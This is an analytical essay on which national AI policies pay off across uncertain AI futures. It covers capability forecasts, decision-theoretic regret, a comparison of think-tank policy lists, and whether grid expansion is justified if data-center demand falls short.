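# No-regret moves in national AI strategy: which policies pay off whatever the timeline, and where each stops doing so

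## What does "no-regret" mean when nobody knows how fast AI will advance?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what to build, fund, permit, regulate and protect in AI. Many of the policies in it take years to have any effect, and their value depends on how capable AI will be by then, which nobody knows. A no-regret move is a policy whose benefits exceed its costs in every AI future considered, including one where AI disappoints. A government can adopt such a policy without first settling the argument over how AI will turn out. In the United States, the usual candidates are more electricity, faster permitting, domestic chip factories, skilled immigration, technical expertise in government and the protection of AI models from theft.

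Uncertainty about how fast AI will advance concerns both timelines and takeoff. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may last months or decades. Either can be short while the other is long. AI could reach human level in 2028 and then improve slowly for twenty years because chips are scarce, or reach it only in 2045 and be far beyond us by 2046. The timeline determines whether a policy with a long lead time (the years between adopting it and its first useful effect) arrives before it is needed, while the length of takeoff determines how long officials have to notice and correct a mistake.

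### Why informed people still disagree about the pace

The most closely watched measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against the human time, and the point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. So a two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. (It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a common misreading.)

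In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported faster growth in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The growth rate looks more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

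People dispute how far this carries over to ordinary work. Unlike METR's tasks, most jobs are not self-contained and a computer cannot mark them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress clearly sped up on several measures but cautions that the effect may be weaker where answers are hard to check. METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Even so, newer models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work.

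In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's figures for real research tasks imply about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9. Comparing the same models on both measures narrows the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. A gap in level alone would not matter much for policy, because going from 12 minutes to 26.7 hours takes about seven doublings, so at METR's pace real-world performance would lag the benchmark by about two years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. If that holds up, the fast forecasts are wrong about the growth rate as well. However, four months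 is a short period to judge from, and Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies, has not published comparable data.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. In the autumn, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

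AI forecasts can change too much within months to be a good guide for planning a power line that takes a decade to build. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, AI will be good enough at research that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the first milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

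Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the shorter timeline but doubts that the same evidence settles whether takeoff will accelerate, which he says "still could go either way". Better AI supplies more research labor, and more research produces better AI. But more labor may not produce more research, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need compute (the chips and data centers on which AI is trained and run). Labor has roughly doubled the pace of research without hitting that limit, which rules out the strictest versions of this objection, though compute could still become a limit later.

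Meanwhile, investors were selling tech stocks. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) traced the November 5 fall to tighter financing, doubts about the return on AI spending, and fear that the Democrats' midterm victory would stall data centers. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) also linked it to voters who had backed limits on data centers. Two weeks later, the week METR published its 3.6-month figure, the Nasdaq index fell 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) interprets the sell-off as investors' judgment on how companies pay for AI, since most of the largest cloud providers now spend more cash than they take in.

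That reading seems right, so the share prices are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do. They are better evidence about how much of the planned construction will happen. UBS analysts cited by Reuters thought construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the US data-center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. "AI disappoints" can therefore mean that the models stop improving, or that they keep improving while money and local consent for data centers run out. Both outcomes are equally bad for someone deciding whether to build a power plant.

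Chorev and Predd (2025), writing for the research organization RAND in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, conclude that because nobody can know AI's exact trajectory, officials should be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are bullish or bearish on AI.

### The climate origin of the term

Climate policy faced a similar problem earlier, when governments had to weigh costly measures against a danger whose size was in dispute. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined a no-regrets policy in the glossary of its *Working Group III* report as one with net social benefits "whether or not there is climate change". To apply the test, an analyst leaves out the benefit of avoided warming and checks whether side benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, cover the cost to society. Insulating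 a drafty school passes if the savings on heating exceed the price of the work. Vanuatu's climate board, the NAB, describes such options in a glossary as "measures worth doing anyway".

If a measure pays for itself, why has nobody done it? The IPCC answered that such measures can exist only where markets or institutions work badly, for instance through missing information, distorted prices or poor regulation, and where a government can fix the problem for less than the fix is worth. Economists who modeled the whole economy as efficient found no free gains, because that assumption ruled them out. Analysts who built their estimates from particular industries assumed waste and sometimes found that cutting emissions saved money. Anyone who calls an AI policy no-regret should likewise be able to name the problem it corrects.

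The IPCC acknowledged that most studies also left out some of the side effects and the costs of putting a policy into practice, which makes the results look too favourable. Its next assessment (IPCC, 2007) added that side benefits might in some cases be as large as the costs of cutting emissions, but that they were hard to estimate and the estimates varied widely.

The climate test needs only one check, because avoided warming can only add to a policy's value. If a policy is worthwhile without that benefit, it is at least as worthwhile with it. AI policy needs more checks because fast AI progress can either raise a policy's value or lower it, for example if the policy helps to build dangerous systems sooner. A no-regret AI policy must therefore be worthwhile not only if AI disappoints but also in the other possible futures, each of which has to be checked separately.

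### Always beneficial and least regretted

In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage used this idea to define the minimax regret rule, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities. Bonanno describes it in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* as an extremely pessimistic rule for decisions under complete ignorance.

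Suppose a government is considering two policies and three possible futures. In the plateau future, AI stalls near its present level. In the steady future, it keeps improving, and in the fast future, it soon automates its own research. Policy A is an ordinary improvement that becomes slightly less valuable the faster AI advances. Policy B is a bet on AI. The payoffs are invented, and regrets are in parentheses.

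| | Plateau | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5 (0) | 4 (1) | 3 (9) | 9 |
| Policy B | −2 (7) | 5 (0) | 12 (0) | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (12) | 12 |

A gains in every future, so it is no-regret in the climate sense. Yet a government that chose A and then met the fast future would wish it had chosen B, by a margin of 9. B's worst case is the plateau, where it trails A by 7. Savage's rule therefore picks B, the one policy here that can lose money. "Always beneficial" compares a policy with doing nothing, and "least regretted" compares it with the best alternative on the table. These are different claims, and evidence for one is no evidence for the other. (Taken literally, "no regret" would mean being the best choice in every future, which neither policy is.)

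Dominance, low regret and robustness are related but distinct ideas. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. A dominates doing nothing, but neither A nor B dominates the other. A low-regret policy leaves a country only slightly worse off if the future it prepares for never comes. A robust policy gives acceptable results in most of the futures considered, but need not be the best in any of them.

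Much of the writing on AI strategy claims robustness, which is a weaker property than no-regret. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay republished by the site Kritik Bakis, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman build eight possible worlds from three questions: whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They then name priorities that hold across "most of them", not all eight. Adding a future to the analysis can shorten the list of moves that pay off in every future but never lengthen it, so a long list of no-regret moves may only mean that the analyst considered few futures.

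Minimax regret has its own weakness. As *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* notes, an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose there is also a policy C that yields 10 in a plateau but loses 5 in the steady future and 10 in the fast one. The rule rejects C, whose largest regret is 22. But C raises the best available payoff in a plateau from 5 to 10, which raises B's largest regret to 12 while A's stays at 9, so the rule now picks A instead of B.

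Assigning probabilities to each future avoids this but reopens the dispute about how fast AI will advance. If someone gives the steady future a one-in-three chance, B has the higher expected payoff once the chance of the fast future passes about 27 percent. A reader persuaded by Lifland and colleagues would choose B, while one persuaded by Naam would probably choose A. Both would still prefer A to doing nothing, and that agreement is the main appeal of a no-regret move.

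A package of policies can pass the no-regret test even if one of its policies fails it. If a government can afford both A and B and their effects simply add together, the pair yields 3, 9 and 15, a gain in every future, although B on its own loses in a plateau.

### Four ways a move can fail

A policy may cost too much if AI disappoints, as with B's −2. The typical case is a stranded asset, something built for demand that never appears but that still has to be paid for. It also matters whether the loss falls on a company's shareholders or on households through their electricity bills.

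A policy may also take effect too late if AI advances quickly. Suppose B takes six years to have any effect and the fast future is two years away. The government would have spent the money without any benefit by then, so B's value in the fast column would fall from 12 to about −2. A's largest regret would then drop from 9 to 1 while B's stayed at 7, and Savage's rule would switch to A. Lead time can therefore reverse a recommendation even when the finished policy would be just as useful. A late policy may still cover its costs if it has enough value outside AI.

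A third danger is that the policy makes rivals race, speeding up AI development and accepting more risk because each fears the other will get there first. The table cannot show this because it assumes that the government's actions don't affect which future happens. Sullivan and Feldman grant that policymakers' decisions can shape which future emerges, at least on the margins. The row of zeros also leaves out how good or bad each future is. Say a country's overall position is worth 100 in the steady future and 40 in a dangerous fast one. A policy that adds 3 in the fast future but also tips the world into it leaves the country at 43, when it could have had 100 by doing nothing.

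Finally, a policy may take money or political attention from something better. Policy A beats doing nothing in all three futures, but if the budget covers only one policy, choosing A yields 1 less than choosing B in the steady future and 9 less in the fast one. The IPCC noted in 2001 that a broader definition could require a no-regrets policy not to rule out even better outcomes, for instance by locking a country in, and that the climate literature had not taken up the idea. A legislature passes few large bills in a session, so a fair test compares each candidate policy with the best other use of the same money and votes.

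## Which policies do the published lists agree on?

Several think tanks and individual authors have published lists of AI policies they expect to be useful however fast the technology advances. The lists overlap less than their shared use of "no-regret" and "robust" suggests. Nearly all recommend technical expertise inside government, about half include more electricity and faster permitting, and hardly any mention skilled immigration. The authors chose their recommendations in very different ways, and only some asked whether a policy could do harm.

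### Lists tested against several futures

The most systematic selection is *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options for Europe from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). It uses five scenarios. In Plateau, progress slows because training data runs short and AI agents remain unreliable. In Big AI, progress continues at today's pace and a few companies come to dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete at the expense of safety. In Diplomacy, an accident or convincing evidence of catastrophic danger leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own research.

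CFG started with more than forty options. Each evaluator judged how urgent and politically feasible each option was, how hard it would be to carry out, and how well it would work across the scenarios. The evaluators also stated their overall confidence in each option and picked their top ten. CFG then kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. If three or more evaluators saw a significant downside to an option in particular scenarios, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial.

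A flag doesn't exclude an option, though, so one that three evaluators thought would do real damage in one future could still end up among the twenty. The method therefore selects for robust options rather than no-regret ones. The top-ten votes make the result slightly harder to interpret, since an evaluator may like an option for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

CFG's verdicts on single options also lean toward benefits. It calls a unified EU capital market "critical" in Big AI and Arms Race, "essential" in Takeoff, "important" in Diplomacy and "valuable" in Plateau. But almost any sound policy is of some use in every future. What matters is whether the use covers the cost, and these grades have no cost in them. (CFG does rate this option low on political feasibility and high on difficulty.)

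CFG warns governments not to treat its twenty options as a menu, because they depend on each other. A jointly run European AI laboratory, for example, needs the computing capacity that a different option would provide. If CFG is right, many of the options are not no-regret on their own, and a government that can pass only some of them needs to know which ones work without the rest. CFG partly addresses this by marking six options as very urgent, including hiring AI experts into government and speeding up approval for computing infrastructure. It describes the set as "suggestions, not prescriptions" and plans to revise it as AI changes.

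Sullivan and Feldman's essay, which *Foreign Affairs* first published in early 2026, considers more futures but tests policies less strictly. It discusses what Washington should do in each of eight worlds, without scores or costs. Even so, it sometimes shows that a policy that is good in one world can be bad in another. If China is racing, superintelligence is possible and breakthroughs are hard to copy, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as anyone can enforce them. If China is racing but AI stays limited and is easy to copy, they think the same controls could in extreme cases hurt the United States in the contest to spread its systems abroad.

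However, Sullivan and Feldman name the priorities they expect to matter in most worlds before this exercise, rather than deriving them from it. The priorities are compute, energy, advanced manufacturing, basic research, talent, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and allies. Energy does not come up again in any of the eight descriptions. It may well matter in all of them, but the essay does not show that it does.

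Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. They also advise asking which policies could be reversed and which would do damage if the choice of world turned out to be wrong. A policy can pass these tests and still be a net loss in several worlds, so Sullivan and Feldman are not really looking for no-regret moves. They say their framework is incomplete, and that they would add a question about whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous if it came within reach. For now, the framework treats danger from AI itself as something to manage within a world rather than something that defines one.

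Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, takes the possibility of harm more seriously than anyone else here and endorses very little. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Marsh wrote the piece as a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of rapid AI progress. It does not represent the group's position, although most of the group's staff tentatively agree with it.

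Marsh sorts the future by who controls AI development and how:

- **Plan A.** The United States, China and perhaps others agree to slow takeoff, and each can check that the others are not training models beyond the agreement.
- **Plan B.** The US government is fully committed but has no strong agreement with its rivals. It builds a lead of at least a year, if necessary by sabotaging other projects, and then spends the lead on having AI systems work out how to make AI safe.
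- **Plan C.** Companies race with little government involvement. The leaders are somewhat worried about safety and gather as much compute as they can, hoping to buy time for safety work later.
- **Plan D.** Companies race and the leader is not worried. A handful of its employees work on the risks.

Marsh thinks Plan A is much better than B, and B better than C or D, but considers C and D the most likely and A the least. A good early policy therefore makes A or B more likely, or improves the outcome whichever plan happens. Few policies clearly do this. Marsh is comfortable with a temporary joint committee of Congress on AGI, a registry of who owns advanced AI chips and where they are, and a ready-made plan for converting data centers to run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh also favors hiring more experts and preparing early for a narrow deal with China.

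Marsh puts five popular proposals on a low-confidence list: data centers secure enough to resist the most capable states, preparations to sabotage rival data centers, export controls on AI chips, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI. Marsh sees a case for each but also ways it might backfire, mostly by making a race worse or an agreement harder to reach.

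The post's weakness is that all four plans assume AGI is coming, so it doesn't test any policy against a future where AI disappoints. A chip registry would be a small loss in that case. Converting data centers on a large scale would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors, a considerable expense if the deal that needs them is never made. Marsh's proposal to first develop the equipment and try it on a few small sites is much easier to defend.

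### Lists built from criteria and argument

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in seven areas. The occasion was a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. IFP found some evidence that companies are getting close to automating such research. It was less sure how dangerous this would be, or whether slowing down would be the right response. So it looked for policies that make sense before anyone settles those questions, and set five criteria for them. A policy should:

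1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Only the third of IFP's five criteria deals with uncertainty about the future, and it is a low-regret test, which a policy can pass just by being cheap. The other four are about avoiding bad side effects. IFP also considers fewer futures than CFG or Sullivan and Feldman do, since its third criterion mainly covers the case where the feared risks don't appear.

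IFP states that all 23 recommendations meet the criteria but does not score them one by one. The case is easy to see for some, such as better government testing of AI, which IFP points out would be useful even without automated research. Other recommendations fit the criteria only loosely. The first criterion hardly applies to building more power lines, because they don't target dangerous AI development. Stricter export controls are meant to put China at a disadvantage, and whether that breaks the fourth criterion depends on how cautious one thinks each country is.

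IFP gives costs for part of its list. It wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, and $80 million a year for an early-warning system for new diseases. For a highly secure data center, it cites RAND's estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. These sums are small for the US government, which supports the low-regret label. But the most expensive items have no comparable estimate. IFP says a fund backed by the largest cloud companies could raise $15 billion to $25 billion over five years for the grid, but it doesn't say what all the power and transmission it wants would cost. It also doesn't estimate the sales that chipmakers would lose to tighter export controls.

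*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, and that the price of preparing hardly matters. The argument assumes that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form the change will take, that a technology with AI's military uses will need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build. The proposals include reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, tests of AI models, better security for model weights, and hiring.

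According to the essay, the burden on companies would be slight. Under one reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock write that governments should be ready to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of public money. Even if there is a 95 percent chance of wasting it, they argue, the remaining 5 percent would justify the cost a thousand times over in expectation.

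For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times what the policy costs, or about $1.7 trillion for the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI. A change as large as the industrial revolution could certainly involve such sums, but the essay does not try to estimate how much better one testing office would make that change go, which is the relevant figure.

This is an expected-value argument, like the one for policy B in the earlier example, so it depends on the probability of transformative AI. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their policies would be redundant if AI stalls, which makes the policies low-regret only while they are cheap. A government that took the advice about unlimited spending literally would lose that advantage, because every dollar it spent would add to the regret if AI stalled.

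Winter and Bullock are more careful about misuse. They discuss whether a government with more capacity would regulate too eagerly or turn its powers against political enemies. Because of the second risk, they leave wider emergency powers off their list, even though such powers would help in a sudden crisis. A critic could reply that good information and skilled staff also help a government that means harm. Winter and Bullock admit this is possible but judge it unlikely.

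The remaining two lists come from an expert meeting and a survey of strategies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) grew out of a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, industry, universities and research groups. Participants could report what others said but not who said it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, was the Federation's partner and funder. Participants disagreed about timelines, and some argued that AGI was too vague or distant to deserve sustained attention, but they largely agreed that the government should plan anyway.

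The Federation of American Scientists afterwards drew up six options: definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, government testing, war games and contingency plans, information-sharing with companies, a central coordination office, and closer work with allies. It notes that participants do not necessarily endorse them, and it did not score the options or estimate their costs. "No-regrets" here means that a step improves preparedness without needing a confident forecast. That is a reasonable aim, but a step can meet this definition and still waste money.

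In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND report, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategy documents, set out six archetypal strategies, and proposed several no-regret steps as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. A step that fits all six makes sense even if people disagree about what the country should be trying to do. It could still be a mistake if AI develops unexpectedly, so it needs a separate test against different futures.

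Michael Mazarr argues more broadly that success depends on society as well as technology. *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a RAND newsletter, summarizes the steps he favors, including AI competence in the public sector, AI skills across society, a better information environment, and reforms to cut bureaucracy. Only the first of these is among the usual six candidates.

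### Where the lists overlap

The table compares the other six lists. "Partly" marks a narrower or related measure, and a dash means the policy is not on the list, which does not imply opposition. Verification means technical ways for one party to check how another uses its compute. Resilience means stronger defenses against the harm AI could do, for instance through cyberattacks or engineered diseases.

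| | IFP | Sullivan and Feldman | CFG | Federation of American Scientists | Winter and Bullock | Marsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and grid | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Faster permitting | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
| Domestic chip factories | – | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Skilled immigration | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Expertise in government | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
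| Protecting model weights | Yes | In some worlds | Partly | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| Verification | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Resilience | Yes | In some worlds | Yes | Partly | – | – |

Expertise in government has by far the widest support. Sullivan and Feldman are the exception, but even they want the government to keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, which would be hard to do without people who understand AI. The five recommendations are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because all of these authors write about how governments should handle AI and were likely to favor government expertise anyway.

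Domestic chip factories and skilled immigration often appear in American no-regret proposals, but they get surprisingly little support in the six lists. None clearly recommends subsidizing chip factories. IFP's chip advice concerns exports, Sullivan and Feldman refer to manufacturing in general, and CFG refers to targeted investment in Europe's semiconductor industry. On immigration, only Sullivan and Feldman mention attracting talent from around the world. The case for both policies has to come from evidence outside these lists.

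Protecting model weights is the only policy in the table with open disagreement. IFP recommends it, as do Winter and Bullock, but Marsh worries that strong security could also hide dangerous progress from outsiders. Sullivan and Feldman would strengthen security if breakthroughs are hard to copy, but they see little benefit in secrecy if AI is limited and easy to copy.

### A shared goal can pass for robustness

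The four policies in the top half of the table all expand a country's capacity to build and use AI. They appear only on the lists of IFP, Sullivan and Feldman, and CFG. IFP wants to extend the American lead, as do Sullivan and Feldman, and CFG wants Europe to become more competitive and less dependent on others. The Federation of American Scientists, Winter and Bullock, and Marsh are mainly concerned with preparing for danger, and they recommend none of the four.

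This disagreement is about what an American lead in AI is good for, and different forecasts explain little of it. IFP and Marsh both think AI may soon automate AI research, but IFP wants more power plants and tighter export controls, while Marsh is unsure whether a larger American lead would help at all.

The choice of goal can make a policy look robust before anyone has tested it. If an analyst counts a larger US lead as a benefit in each of eight worlds, any cheap policy that widens the lead will pass in all eight, however else the worlds differ. Sullivan and Feldman are at least explicit about their goal. They define success before they describe any of the worlds, and their definition includes keeping and extending American advantages over China.

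IFP is also explicit about wanting to extend the US lead, and lists seven of its 23 recommendations under that aim, including those on electricity, data centers and model weights. It presents the lead as a means to safety. With more time, American companies could move compute from automated research to safety work, and the government would have more leverage in negotiations. This is plausible, but it depends on the companies using the time that way, and none of the recommendations commits them to it. The proposed guidelines for managing rapid progress would be a planning exercise, which nobody would have to follow exactly.

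A policy can also look better than it is because of the futures chosen to test it. CFG includes a plateau, and four of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds have no superintelligence, but these futures are only mildly disappointing. AI still has impressive scientific, economic and military uses in the four worlds, and in CFG's plateau it spreads widely while Europe catches up with the leaders. None of the scenario sets has a separate future in which the models keep improving but funding for data centers runs out, though Sullivan and Feldman caution within one world that investors might panic too early. IFP's list has no such scenario either, but it does include an insurance pool, funded by developers, that would protect electricity customers if a promised data center is never built.

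## Do new power plants and transmission lines pay off if AI demand falls short?

Power plants and transmission lines have an advantage over most AI policies because almost everyone uses electricity. A line built for data centers can also serve factories, electric vehicles and heat pumps, so a country that overestimates AI demand should still find customers for the power. How well this works depends on how fast other demand grows, whether it grows in the same places, and who pays for the plants and lines until it does.

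### How much of the new demand comes from data centers

US data centers used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, between 4 and 5 percent of the country's electricity. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the independent Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9 to 17 percent. The range is wide because nobody knows how many planned projects companies will finish. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario counts most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario counts all projects in both groups, plus 30 percent of those in early planning.

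Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reach a similar range using a different method in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They start from expected shipments of chips and servers and model how much power each machine draws. Their central estimate for 2030 is 11.8 percent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

Neither range includes a future where AI disappoints. Smith and colleagues vary factors such as how long chips last and how heavily they are used, but deliberately leave out big shifts in technology or markets. EPRI's low scenario still has data-center demand doubling. The forecasts also change quickly. In May 2024, EPRI expected data centers to use 4.6 to 9.1 percent of US electricity by 2030 (reported in S&P Global, 2024), and its new range starts where that one ended.

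The no-regret case depends more on growth in all other demand, and estimates of that growth differ widely. Smith and colleagues combine their estimate with forecasts from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. They calculate that other uses add 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers account for only a third of all growth. EPRI expects total demand to grow by 2 to 3.6 percent a year, depending on the scenario. Subtracting data centers leaves only about 250 to 300 TWh of other growth by 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 40 percent of total growth in the low scenario and two-thirds in the high one. Smith and colleagues caution that their comparison assumes NERC counts data centers the way they do. If NERC counts more of them, some of the 926 TWh is also data-center demand.

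If utilities build for EPRI's high scenario and demand follows the low one, they would have 410 TWh of unneeded supply a year. Growth in other customers' demand would absorb that in less than three years at the NERC-based rate, but would take eight to ten years at the rate EPRI's figures imply. Factories may not add much to that growth. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) reports that spending on factory construction fell 22 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs.

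### How a data center gets connected, and why the queue misleads

Interconnection is the process of studying a new power plant or large electricity user and connecting it to the grid. A data-center developer applies to the local utility, stating how many megawatts it wants and when. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load and which upgrades they need. They then agree on who pays, the utility builds the upgrades, and the data center switches on and increases its power use over several years. If the region also needs new power plants, those must go through a separate interconnection process.

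Waiting for a study can delay a project, but construction usually causes the longest delays. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) gives lead times of about four years for a large gas plant and more than ten for an average overhead transmission line. The most recent US nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. A data center takes only a few years, so utilities have to start building for customers who have not yet committed.

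Utilities forecast demand partly from the queue of applications for power. But applying is often cheap, and some developers apply to several utilities and keep whichever offer comes fastest, so a single data center can appear in several forecasts. Georgia Power is an extreme case. According to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, its pipeline of large users could in theory demand more than 68 gigawatts (GW) in 2032, about four times the highest demand the utility has ever served. More than 60 of those gigawatts come from projects with no binding commitment.

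Projects that do get built also tend to use less power than they requested. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, found that large users due to start between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centers reached only about half the load they had requested. It now assumes that contracted projects will start 180 days late and use half the load they requested. Its adjusted forecast for 2030 includes only 37 percent of the total load that developers have requested. Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, reports that James Burke, who heads the power producer Vistra, blames speculation by developers for the inflated queues.

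Demand may also be weakening. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Orennia estimates the midterm elections put 191 GW of planned data centers at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the federal Energy Information Administration expects electricity generation to grow by 2.7 percent in 2026 but only 1.2 percent in 2027, below the average rate in EPRI's low scenario.

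The best-known American failure to forecast electricity demand happened in the Pacific Northwest. Demand there had grown 7 percent a year for two decades, and forecasters around 1970 assumed that it would keep growing at that rate. A public power agency in Washington State started building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the 1970s broke the trend, the agency finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never produced any power. The case is a serious challenge to the no-regret argument for grid expansion, because the agency was relying on ordinary demand to fill its plants, and the argument relies on the same demand to use new capacity if AI doesn't.

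Planning for low demand is also risky. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above what its planners had prepared for, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days. According to slides in the National Academies' *Impact of Data Centers on the Grid*, underestimating demand has become harmful too, because infrastructure already lags behind. The slides recommend plans that leave room to expand later.

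### Is electricity what limits AI?

More power leads to more AI only where power is the scarcest input, and in China it isn't. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate how much power the computers at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia can draw. They counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings can get rid of, which limits how much power the computers can use. They estimate that four buildings have room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them are running.

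Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI sites in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute. Huawei's main chip at Horinger performs about three-quarters as much computation as an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 performs two and a half times as much. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

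The gap in data centers is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data-center capacity in China and 56 GW in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge power build-out could help it catch up. This is plausible, since plentiful electricity makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but more power stations cannot make up for a lack of chips.

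The United States has the opposite problem, with better access to chips and a slow grid. EPRI notes that a significant number of American developers are building power plants at their own sites. They would have less reason to do so if the grid could serve them in time. Still, power may not remain the main limit. In a May 2026 analysis cited by RMI, JP Morgan found that builders had not started on more than 60 percent of the data-center capacity planned for 2027. Some of those projects may be waiting for power, and others for money or local consent. If money runs out first, a new power line will not produce any more AI, and its value will depend entirely on other users.

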